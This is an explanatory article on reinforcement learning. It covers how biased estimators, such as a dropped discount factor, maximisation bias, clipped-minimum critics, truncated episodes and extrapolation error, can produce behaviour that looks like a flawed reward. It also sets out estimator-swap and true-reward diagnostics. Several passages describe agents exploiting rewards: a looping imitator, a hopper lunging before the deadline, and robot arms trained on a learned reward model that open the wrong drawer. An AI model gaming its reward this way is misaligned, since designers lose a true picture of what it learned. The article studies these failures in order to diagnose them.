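To an observer, the agent seems to give up 100 points for a 2-point bonus, so the bonus looks badly designed. Suppose an engineer removes it by setting both middle rewards to 0. The update becomes 2p(1 − p), and the agent learns to choose a₁ everywhere. The edit works by removing a conflict that a correct update would have handled, so a successful change to the reward is weak evidence that the reward was misspecified.

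Few people train with γ at 0, but Nota and Thomas note that longer problems can produce similar failures at 0.99 or higher. One such problem puts the second choice 100 steps after the first, and the reward of plus or minus 100 another 500 steps later, with no rewards in between. At γ = 0.99, the shortened update is about −0.69p(1 − p), while the true gradient is about +1.02p(1 − p) for the discounted return and +198p(1 − p) for the undiscounted return.

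The shared parameter is also plausible. Agents often have to act the same way in different situations because they cannot observe the difference or their network does not represent it.

### When the discount is responsible

Nota and Thomas contrast this with an example in which the agent is short-sighted because its objective heavily discounts later rewards. The agent can take a₁ for 1 point immediately or a₂ for 2 points two steps later. If p is the probability of taking a₁ and γ is 0.5, the discounted return is 0.5 + 0.5p and the undiscounted return is 2 − p. The update is 0.5p(1 − p), so p goes to 1. The agent then always takes a₁, which is the best policy with discounting and the worst without it.

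Restoring the outer factor would change nothing here, because the only choice that matters comes at step 0, where the factor is 1. The discount determines which behaviour scores higher, as it does with the 9-point pit in Jueng's grid. If the designer wanted the agent to wait, the remedy is to raise γ above about 0.71, where 2γ² exceeds 1 and waiting scores higher.

### Raising the discount factor during training

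Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, gives a partial defence of the shortened update. He treats it as an approximation to the gradient of the *undiscounted* return J and works out the error exactly:

$$F(\theta) = \nabla J(\theta) - (1-\gamma)\sum_s V_\gamma(s)\,\nabla \sum_{t\ge 1} \Pr(s_t = s)$$

The last term is the policy's effect on which states the agent visits later, and the shortened update ignores part of it. In the counterexample with the 100-point reward, the undiscounted gradient is 198p(1 − p) and the error is 200(1 − γ)p(1 − p), so the update points the right way whenever γ is above 0.01.

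Because the error shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, raising γ slowly towards 1 can remove it. Nota proves that the undiscounted return then converges and its gradient goes to zero, if the step sizes αᵢ and discount factors γᵢ satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty, \qquad \alpha_i \ge c\,(1-\gamma_i)$$

for some positive constant c. Step sizes of 1/i with discount factors of 1 − 1/i would do. The last condition makes the error fade at least as fast as the step size.

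A zero gradient guarantees only a stationary point, which may be a poor local optimum. The proof also assumes episodes of limited length and a bound on how sharply the policy responds to its parameters, and Nota concedes that standard neural networks rarely meet that bound. The theorem does not make a fixed γ of 0.99 safe either, because the limit on the error grows with episode length. In the stretched example above, the error is large enough to reverse a gradient of 198p(1 − p).

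### How much the omission matters in practice

The shortened update often works better than the correct one. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, compared ordinary PPO with a version that restores the outer factor. Their 12 tasks combined two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with several discount factors. Ordinary PPO did better on 8 of the 12, even when they measured the discounted return.

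Part of the reason is that the correct update learns little from late steps. Episodes could last 1,000 steps, but at γ = 0.99 the outer factor is already down to 0.007 at step 500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that late steps still help the network learn features that are also useful early on, such as how the robot's joints move.

They tested this explanation with a network that has two outputs on top of shared layers. One output controls the robot and is trained with the outer factor. The other is trained on the part of the update that the factor removes, and it affects the robot only by changing the shared layers. This design improved on the restored-factor version in all 8 of those tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them. Better features therefore seem to account for much of PPO's lead.

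Zhang and colleagues then reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, once the outer factor had fallen below 0.05 (around step 59 at γ = 0.95). The reversed rewards hardly affect the discounted return, but ordinary PPO learns from them at full weight. Ordinary PPO now lost by a large margin to the version with the factor restored on 10 of the 12 tasks. Omitting the factor helps when late states require the same behaviour as early ones but hurts when they require the opposite, as in Nota and Thomas's counterexample.

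Raising γ also has drawbacks. When the goal was the undiscounted return, Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 and always got the best results with γ below 1. A lower γ reduces variance and also seems to make the value function easier to learn. Nota's schedule removes a bias, but updates may become noisier and value estimates worse as γ approaches 1.

### Learning from another policy's data

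The outer factor is one case of a more general requirement that the update give each state the right weight. The same problem arises in *off-policy* learning, where the agent improves a target policy π using data collected by a different behaviour policy μ. Actor-critic algorithms do this by learning both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic).

A common off-policy objective averages the target policy's value over the states that the behaviour policy visits. If d_μ(s) is the share of time that μ spends in state s, the product rule gives its gradient as

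$$\nabla_\theta \sum_s d_\mu(s)\,v_\pi(s) = \sum_s d_\mu(s) \sum_a \big[\,q_\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s) + \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta q_\pi(s,a)\,\big]$$

OffPAC, an influential off-policy algorithm from 2012, keeps the term with ∇π and drops the term with ∇q, which is hard to estimate. The dropped term describes how changing the policy in later states alters the value of actions taken now.

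Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, prove that changing the weights recovers the full gradient. In place of d_μ(s), each state gets an *emphatic weighting* m(s):

$$m(s') = d_\mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} m(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

Here P is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. A state's weight now includes a share of the weight of every state that leads to it under the target policy, so a state that μ rarely visits can still have a large weight.

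Their counterexample has three states. In S0, action A0 leads to S1 and A1 leads to S2. S1 and S2 have the same representation in the policy, so its action probabilities must be the same in both, although A0 is better in S1 and A1 is better in S2. The behaviour policy chooses A1 three quarters of the time, so the proportion of time steps is 0.5 in S0, 0.125 in S1 and 0.375 in S2. The target policy starts close to the best one, choosing A0 with probability 0.9 in every state.

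Even with exact values, OffPAC's update moved the policy away from this good start until it chose A1 everywhere, which lowered the objective. The emphatic update raised the objective until the policy chose A0 everywhere, the best it could do without telling S1 and S2 apart.

To see why, suppose A0 earns 2 in S1, A1 earns 1 in S2, all other rewards are 0 and there is no discounting. (Imani and colleagues use the same two-to-one ratio in a version with continuous actions.) The two weightings compare as follows at the starting policy.

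| Weighting | Weight of S1 | Weight of S2 | Push towards A0 | Push towards A1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy's visits | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 | A1 becomes more likely |
| Emphatic | 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.575 | 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.425 | 1.15 | 0.425 | A0 becomes more likely |

As OffPAC makes A1 more likely in S1, going to S1 stops being worthwhile, so the policy in S0 also shifts to A1. With these rewards, the objective is 1.08 for the initial policy, 1.25 for a policy that always takes A0, and 0.875 for one that always takes A1. Scoring the policy by the intended behaviour would again show a learning failure.

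*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) connects this to the missing discount factor. If only the return from the start of the episode matters and the agent learns from its own data, the emphatic weights at successive steps are 1, γ, γ² and so on, which is the outer factor. The paper also explains why OffPAC often performs well. If the policy can adjust its behaviour in each state separately, that behaviour can be optimal in every state, and the weights no longer affect where learning can settle. A large network may come close to this, so the danger is greatest when the network is small or the agent sees only part of its situation.

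The emphatic weights are hard to estimate. Imani and colleagues' method multiplies together ratios of the two policies' action probabilities along each path, and the product can be very noisy. In the three-state problem, half the correction was enough to reach the best policy, and a quarter did worse but still much better than OffPAC. In an 11-state problem with longer paths, the estimated weights did clearly worse than the exact ones. Graves and colleagues later trained a separate function to predict the weights, and this approach performed at least as well as OffPAC in every setting they tested.

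### Calculating the update in a small model

An engineer can check for this kind of fault without training anything, using a model with a few states, known transition probabilities and the written reward. States that the real agent cannot distinguish must also share parameters in the model, because the failures above depend on that sharing.

Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between non-terminal states under the current policy, r_π the expected reward in each state and d₀ the probabilities of the starting states. The values v, the state weights w and the exact expected update F are then

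$$v = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi \qquad w^\top = d_0^\top (I-P_\pi)^{-1} \qquad F(\theta) = \sum_s w(s)\sum_a q_\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)$$

where q_π(s, a) is the expected reward for the action plus γ times the expected v of the next state. These weights match an implementation that omits the outer factor. Replacing P_π with γP_π in the formula for w restores the factor, and for OffPAC w is d_μ.

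The next step is to compare F with the true gradient, which the engineer can find by changing each parameter slightly and recalculating the return. If the dot product of the two is negative, the update points the wrong way.

A positive dot product at one policy does not guarantee a good result, so the engineer should also run repeated updates from both the real starting policy and a policy close to the intended behaviour. The engineer should track the action probabilities rather than the parameters, which may grow without limit, as θ did in the counterexample. When the probabilities settle, the engineer calculates the resulting policy's return, with and without discounting, and compares it with the return of the intended behaviour.

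If the intended behaviour scores higher and the exact update still leads away from it, more data will not help. Repeating the calculation with the correct weights shows whether the weighting is the cause. If the exact update reaches the intended behaviour but the real agent does not, the cause is more likely another learning failure, such as errors in the value estimates or a mismatch between the sampling and training software. If the update settles on a policy that outscores the intended behaviour, the reward needs fixing. Engineers often can't tell which states a real network fails to distinguish, so they should try several groupings.

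## Value estimates that are systematically too high or too low

Most agents also have to learn their value estimates, and several common methods learn values that are wrong in a predictable direction.

An error of the same size in every value estimate usually does little harm. If every estimate is 5 points too high, the best action still has the highest estimate. But if the error is larger for some actions than for others, a worse action can get a higher estimate than a better one, and the agent may choose it.

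### Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

Suppose an agent can take 1 point and stop, or enter a room with ten slot machines that pay 0 on average. The room is worth 0, but the agent has only estimates of what each machine pays. Let each estimate have an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The agent uses Q-learning, as in Jueng's grid, and moves each estimate towards the *target*

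$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

It therefore values the room at the highest of the ten estimates. That number is at least as high as the estimate for any particular machine, including the best one. If the individual estimates Q are right on average about the true values q, averaging over the errors gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q(a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(a)] = \max_a q(a)$$

The difference between the two sides is the *maximisation bias*. For the ten machines, the chance that all the estimates are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the highest estimate is then

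$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \,\frac{d}{dx}\Phi(x)^{10}\,dx \approx 1.54$$

With no discounting, the agent values a worthless room at 1.54 on average and turns down the guaranteed point about 82% of the time.

Under the original payouts, taking the point scored 1 and gambling scored 0, so the reward already favoured the right choice. But an observer who saw the agent gamble would probably conclude that the reward makes jackpots too attractive. Halving the payouts would seem to confirm this, because the agent then usually takes the point. It does so because halving the payouts also halves the noise, which lowers the room's average estimate to 0.77.

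More data reduces the bias if each estimate is a plain average. With n payouts per machine, the bias is 1.54/√n, which is below 1 once n reaches 3. The bias shrinks much more slowly when an agent learns its estimates partly from its other estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows this with roulette. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which pays $0. At a discount factor of 0.95, the expected return from betting forever is about −$1.05. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning still valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67.

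Those updates used a step size of 1/n for the nth update. An overestimate of one bet's value raises the target for every bet, and with these step sizes a tenfold increase in updates removes only about 11% of an existing overestimate. Larger steps brought the values down to about $9.60, still far above the true value.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that estimation errors from any source can cause the bias, even when payouts aren't random. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The researchers also fitted curves to exact, noise-free values at a few states. The highest curve was above the truth almost everywhere, and more flexible curves made the overestimation worse because they were less accurate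 between the sampled states.

### Using one estimate to choose and another to evaluate

The bias comes from using the same errors to pick an action and to judge it. *Double estimation* splits the experience into two sets and learns a separate estimate from each. One estimate, Q₁, picks the action a* that it ranks highest, and the other, Q₂, supplies the value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_2(a^*) \mid a^*\big] = q(a^*) \le \max_a q(a) \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a Q_1(a)$$

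In the room of slot machines, Q₂'s estimate averages 0 whichever machine Q₁ picks, so the bias disappears and the guaranteed point is worth more on average.

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) compares the two methods on a small problem. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with a reward of zero. Going left leads to a state with many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks its action at random a tenth of the time, so it goes left at least 5% of the time.

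Over 10,000 runs, Q-learning at first went left much more often than right, and even after long training it went left about 5% more often than was optimal. The step size stayed at 0.1, so recent payouts kept the estimates noisy. Double Q-learning was essentially unaffected.

The correction doubles the memory but not the computation per step. It can also make values too low. Suppose one machine is worth 1 and another 0, again with unit noise in each estimate. Q₁ picks the wrong machine about 24% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76, while the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. The true answer is 1, so the double estimate is slightly further off here. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is too low on average whenever a suboptimal action might be picked.

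### The Atari experiments

DQN (deep Q-network) was the first widely known system to play many Atari games from screen images. It estimates action values with a neural network and calculates its targets with an older copy of that network, which it refreshes periodically. Van Hasselt and colleagues found in 2015 that DQN overestimated action values in all 49 games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its score fell as its estimates rose.

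Double DQN, a corrected version of DQN, has the current network pick the next action and an older copy of the network evaluate it. The two algorithms were otherwise identical, with the same reward and settings. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. In Asterix it rose from 70% to 180%. The game's points can't fully explain DQN's poor play in Asterix, because the same points produced much better play with a different estimator.

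The results varied between games. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its values. In Centipede, the corrected version did worse than DQN, scoring 21% compared with 63%.

Double DQN also leaves much of the bias in place, because the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, in which their agents earned no reward. They trained two value functions on different batches of data, each supplying targets for the other. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47.

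Removing more of the bias did not always improve play. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the two value functions separate networks, the estimates often became too low, and the overall gain over Double DQN dropped from 31% to 23%. When they also gave each network its own store of experience, overestimation fell further and the agents played much worse. Separate networks lose the benefit of shared features, and separate stores give each network less varied data.

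Their way of measuring the bias is also useful for diagnosis. They ran the trained agent, averaged the values it predicted for the actions it took, and subtracted the average discounted return that followed. The comparison has to use the reward from training. Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so comparing their predictions with the game's score would be meaningless.

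### Taking the minimum of two critics

Actor-critic methods have the same problem even without an explicit maximum, because the policy moves towards whatever the critic overvalues. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced the now common remedy of training two critics and using the lower of their estimates in the target. This target cannot introduce more overestimation than the ordinary target does.

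It can easily produce the opposite error. If two critics are each right on average about an action worth q, with errors of standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the lower estimate averages

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(Q_1,Q_2)\big] = q - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

where π is the number 3.14. With independent errors and σ at 1, an option worth 1 gets an average estimate of 0.44, so the agent will tend to settle for a certain 0.5. It now looks timid, and an observer may decide that the reward punishes failure too heavily. Bootstrapping adds to the problem. At a discount factor of 0.99, a shortfall of 0.1 in every target accumulates to 10 points over a long task.

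Taking the minimum causes no underestimation when the critics' errors are perfectly correlated, and *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) likewise finds none when the correlation is high. It adds that varied rewards make the estimates more variable, which lowers the minimum further. The method's original paper presents it as a benefit that states with more certain estimates receive higher values, which keeps the policy closer to those states. In a real agent, the underestimation from taking the minimum and the overestimation from the policy favouring overvalued actions partly cancel, so the direction of the remaining error has to be measured.

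### Time limits recorded as true endings

Training often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can start again somewhere else. If the task has no time limit, the rewards that would have followed still count, and the target should include the estimated value of the last state. Software often treats the cut-off as a real ending and leaves that value out.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99. Every state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Ten steps before the cut-off, adding up the remaining rewards gives only

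$$1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^9 = \frac{1-0.99^{10}}{1-0.99} \approx 9.6$$

An agent that cannot observe how much time is left in an episode receives high targets for a state early on and low ones for the same state near the end, and it learns a value in between. If each step has a 1 in 50 chance of being the last, a one-step learner with a discount factor of 0.99 behaves as if it were 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. A reward of 10 points that is 35 steps away should be worth 7.0 but gets an estimate of 3.5, so the agent prefers 4 points now. An observer would call the agent short-sighted and increase the distant reward or raise the discount factor, although both were already correct.

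Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the error on a grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move loses 1 point, and episodes stop after three steps. Ordinary Q-learning always headed for the nearer goal, which could make it look as if the smaller reward had been set too high. When the targets included the value of the state at the cut-off, the agent always headed for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy when there is no time limit.

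If the deadline is part of the task, the right correction is to tell the agent how much time is left. On the same grid, an agent with this information went to the nearer goal when it could get there in time and otherwise stayed where it was. The ordinary agent kept walking towards goals it could not reach in time, losing a point with each step, so it was wrong whether or not the deadline is part of the task.

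Pardo and colleagues also tested both corrections on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With the cut-off value included, PPO trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the agent was given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the end, which gained it some extra distance. This is the best behaviour under an objective that stops at the deadline, although it looks like gaming. If the designer wanted a robot that keeps hopping, the objective is misspecified.

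Including the final value makes the target depend on an estimate, which may be poor for states the agent has rarely visited, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting positions. The software also has to record timeouts separately from real endings. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from including the final value, particularly on the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, and notes that researchers often don't document whether they do this.

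### Hidden rewards for surviving or finishing early

True terminations can also cause problems when the reward is learned. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from an expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward increases with that probability. Standard implementations assign no further reward once an episode ends.

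The reward formula determines whether that zero is attractive to the agent. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains by delaying the end of the episode. Another choice, log D, is never positive, so the agent avoids further losses by ending the episode quickly.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy goes from the first to the second, back to the first, to the second again and only then to the goal. The best discriminator between these two policies gives D = 1/2 for the first move, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With base-10 logarithms, as in the paper, −log(1 − D) gives rewards of about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

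$$R_{\text{expert}} = 0.30 + 0.99(0.48) \approx 0.77$$

$$R_{\text{loop}} = 0.30 + 0 + 0.98(0.30) + 0.97(0.48) \approx 1.06$$

Looping earns more reward than the behaviour the agent was supposed to copy, so intended-behaviour scoring correctly identifies the reward as misspecified. A better learner would only loop more reliably. The error comes from combining an always-positive reward with an automatic zero at the end of the episode, not from the expert's demonstrations, so collecting more of them would not remove it.

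The same combination can make imitation look more successful than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because Hopper rewards staying upright and a constant positive reward encourages the agent to do so. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator learned the expert's behavior.

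A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's poor actions, so most rewards are negative. Agents often learn to end the episode early. A designer who sees a robot repeatedly throwing itself to the ground might look for an excessive penalty on movement, when the robot is actually falling because ending the episode avoids further negative rewards.

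The correction is to also learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. If that reward is r_end per step, the final action earns its own reward plus γ r_end/(1 − γ). An early ending then earns less reward because it differs from the expert's behaviour. On two robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, the uncorrected method failed completely with 600 demonstrations, while the corrected one quickly learned to imitate them.

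With γ at 0.99, however, any error in the learned final reward is multiplied by 99. Kostrikov and colleagues found that applying the formula directly was much less stable than learning the value gradually. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes two practical drawbacks. The method formally turns a task that ends into one that never does, and every environment needs extra code to supply the additional state.

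### Actions missing from the data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try new actions. The log might contain runs in which a robot drives at 60% to 80% of its top speed, with returns that rise from 6 to 8. A critic that extends this trend will value full speed at 10, but if the robot tips over at full speed, the true return may be −5. The agent then drives at full speed and crashes. An observer might blame the reward for speed, although under that reward driving at 80% returns 8 and crashing returns −5.

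An offline agent can misjudge the value of actions that are missing from its data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this *extrapolation error* and warns that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad when the data contains no similar action. Maximisation and bootstrapping then make the error worse. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) gives the example of an agent that overestimates the value of going at full speed. If it could act, it would try full speed, see the poor result and correct its estimate, but an offline agent never sees that result. The networks are also smooth, so raising the value of a nearby action can raise the mistaken estimate further.

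*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) provides direct evidence that critics favour extreme actions. The logged actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size, but the actions that the critics valued most were almost always at the limit. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces overestimation to unfamiliar actions, whose value estimates have larger errors that accumulate from one update to the next.

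Agents that collect their own data are less prone to extrapolation error, but it can still occur. *For SALE* (2023) reports it in online training with a method that learns a detailed joint representation of each state and action. The representation's extra dimensions can make an untried action look very different from those in the data.

One widely used correction, conservative Q-learning, lowers the value estimates for actions with little or no logged data. The agent may therefore pass over a good action merely because nobody had tried it, and an observer may then think the reward discourages trying new actions. Staying close to the logged behaviour can also hide a bad reward if that behaviour was good.

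### Costs that look lower than they are

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its return while keeping the expected total of a separate safety cost, such as the number of collisions, within a fixed budget. A cost critic estimates this total, and even a uniform error matters because the agent compares the estimate with that budget. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) contrasts a reward critic, which only has to rank actions correctly, with a cost critic, whose underestimates can lead the agent to accept an unsafe policy.

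Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated cost tends to underestimate its true cost, just as choosing the one with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate its true value. Suppose the budget is 25 and ten policies each have a true cost of 30, estimated with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate averages 30 − 1.54 × 5, or 22.3. An agent that picks this policy appears to stay within budget but actually exceeds it by 5. Its designer may think the budget was too loose or the cost function too lenient, even though together they correctly ruled out all ten policies.

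*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key reason agents violate constraints during training. Its method stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost when the agent returns to similar ones. A further correction limits the bias this adds. In experiments, the method significantly reduced violations, with performance comparable to existing methods.

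Other methods deliberately overestimate risk. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost critics and compares an upper estimate with the budget. In the example, adding one standard deviation raises the estimate from 22.3 to 27.3, which is over the budget of 25, so the policy is correctly rejected. The same margin would also reject a policy with a true cost of 21 and an accurate average estimate, since 21 + 5 is over 25. The agent gives up some reward by rejecting safe policies, and if the margin is too wide, it may find no policy it is allowed to use.

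Running the trained policy and recording its actual costs distinguishes a biased critic from a misspecified cost function. If the critic predicted a cost of 22 and the recorded cost is 30, the estimate was too low. If the recorded cost is also 22 but the robot is still hurting people, the cost function omits the harm, and a more cautious critic will not fix that.

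## Swapping the estimator while the reward stays fixed

Scoring the intended behaviour can show that a learner failed, but not which part of its training caused the failure. An *estimator swap* tests one possible cause. The engineer retrains the agent with a different estimator, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the unwanted behaviour changes. Replacing DQN with Double DQN was one such swap. Another is removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation to see whether a language model stays overconfident.

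### From a suspected term to a prediction

The test starts by picking one term in the update as the possible source of bias, such as the missing outer discount factor. PPO as a whole is too broad because it combines clipping, a value network, an advantage formula and much else.

Next, the engineer works out on paper which behaviour the term should produce. In Nota and Thomas's counterexample, where γ is 0, the update gives the agent's second choice a weight of 1 when the correct weight is 0. For any weight w in between, the expected update is

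$$F(\theta) = 2p(1-p) - 4w\,p(1-p) = (2-4w)\,p(1-p)$$

This is positive when w is below 0.5 and negative above 0.5. The agent should therefore learn the best policy at weights of 0 and 0.25, and the worst at 0.75 and 1. Training at several weights is a stricter test than comparing only 0 and 1, because an accidental difference between two programs is unlikely to reverse the behaviour at the predicted weight.

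The derivation should also show when the swap will have no effect. For example, if the policy can choose its actions independently in each state, correcting the state weights should not change the policy that learning converges to. If the swap does change the final behaviour, something other than the weights is responsible.

The engineer then changes that term alone. Both versions, or *arms*, of the experiment use the same written reward, starting model, amount of computation, and prompts or starting states. The agents' experience will soon differ because their policies do. It is easiest to change only one term within a single program, because implementations of the same algorithm can differ in other ways. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran three public implementations of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, on the HalfCheetah robot with the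 same network size and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, list nine details of the standard PPO code that the original paper omits or barely describes. Two of them rescale and clip the rewards, so switching libraries can change the reward that was supposed to stay fixed.

Finally, the engineer measures the unwanted behaviour itself as well as the written return, because either one alone is ambiguous.

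| After the swap | Written return rises | Written return falls |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behaviour falls | The old estimator was probably keeping the agent from better behaviour | The new estimator may just be too weak to find an exploit |
| Unwanted behaviour rises | The reward probably favours the behaviour, and the new estimator is better at finding it | The new estimator is probably the one pushing the wrong way |

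### Crossing the swap with a trusted reward

A *true-reward control* keeps the algorithm and replaces the reward with one the designer trusts, such as a simulator's record of whether the task is complete. Ng recommends the same idea for any system with several components, replacing one component's output with the correct output and seeing how much the system improves.

The two tests work best together. A two-by-two design trains a policy with each combination of estimator (old or new) and reward (written or trusted). The percentages below, which are invented, show how often a warehouse robot parks instead of delivering its parcel.

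| Invented case | Old estimator, written reward | New estimator, written reward | Old estimator, trusted reward | New estimator, trusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure estimator effect | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Pure reward effect | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Interaction, both faults needed | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Interaction, either fault enough | 60% | 60% | 60% | 10% |

The *interaction* is the effect of the swap under the written reward minus its effect under the trusted one:

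$$I = (Y_{\text{old, written}} - Y_{\text{new, written}}) - (Y_{\text{old, trusted}} - Y_{\text{new, trusted}})$$

It is 0 in the first two rows, 50 points in the third and −50 in the fourth.

When both faults are needed to produce the 50 excess points, changing either the estimator or the reward removes all of them, so they can't be divided between the two faults. Nota and Thomas's agent shows the same pattern even though its reward was sound, so an interaction between estimator and reward does not prove that the reward is partly at fault.

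When either fault alone is enough to cause the failure, fixing only one of them does not help. An engineer who tries only the swap or only the control will therefore wrongly rule out whichever part was changed, the estimator or the reward. The robot with a docking bonus of 12 and a value network that cannot recognise the corridor is an example, because it has both faults.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested two explanations for why its weakly trained agents showed no internal sign of tracking a hidden state that their task depended on. Either the optimiser was weak, or agents cannot learn such tracking from a reward given only at the end of an episode. The two-by-two experiment crossed two algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two ways of spreading the final reward over earlier steps, using five seeds and a decision rule fixed before the PPO results came in. Switching to PPO made most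 of the difference, and the paper withdrew its stronger claim about sparse rewards. Because the PPO arm also added generalised advantage estimation and normalised advantages, the failure can be attributed to the weaker training setup as a whole but not to any one part of it.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* relies on true-reward controls. In its main task, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the drawer above it is partly open. Robometer, a learned reward model, scores eight video frames of each attempt. Before reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open, which counts as a wrong-object failure.

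The experimenters trained this policy with PPO eight times on Robometer's score and eight times on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. All the runs used the same starting policy, optimiser and budget. Success rose by 10.0 points with Robometer and 14.5 with the simulator's reward, while wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 points with Robometer but only 1.9 with the simulator's.

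Wrong-object failures increased by at least 7.4 points with Robometer and by at most 4.1 points with the simulator's reward. Only two of the 12,870 ways to divide 16 runs into two groups of eight separate the results this completely, so the p-value is 2/12,870, or about 0.0002. The two sets of policies ended up about equally far from the starting policy, with KL divergences of 2.46 and 2.33 per decision, so the difference does not come from one reward moving the policy further. On a physical robot, the Robometer policies had wrong-object failures in 24.2% of trials and the control policies in 10.0%.

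A narrower control showed which part of the reward was responsible. After each attempt, the simulator put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original position, and Robometer scored the re-rendered frames. Wrong-object failures then rose by only 1.9 points over three runs. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from removing the credit for the wrong drawer.

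*CriticHack* also crosses the reward with the algorithm in a smaller experiment, where the policy only chooses among 24 fixed noise sequences that guide the robot's movements. Adding up its drawer runs gives these rates of wrong-object failure:

| Algorithm | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on true completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, three runs | 19 of 96 (20%) | 80 of 96 (83%) | 9 of 96 (9%) |
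| GRPO, two runs | 22 of 128 (17%) | 107 of 128 (84%) | 1 of 128 (1%) |

The effect comes almost entirely from the reward. Changing the reward moves the rate by 74 points under PPO and 83 under GRPO, while changing the algorithm moves it by at most 9. The comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm completely, because the PPO version has an entropy bonus and the GRPO version has a KL penalty. Five runs is also a small sample.

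Scoring only the intended behaviour could have led to a different conclusion. On the policy used for the eight-run comparison, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so a learner that always succeeded would have earned more. The reward still encouraged wrong-object failures because they scored far above the average attempt (0.32) and training stopped well short of the optimum.

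### When a swap changes more than the estimator

A new estimator often changes how far each update moves the policy. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO a larger network, the KL divergence of its updates became about 33 times as large, and its score on the Hopper robot fell from 2,790 to 61. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the step, so the steps were nearly six times as long. To control for this, researchers can record the KL divergence between successive policies under both estimators and adjust the learning rates until the two match. Repeating the comparison at several learning rates shows whether the result depends on the learning rate.

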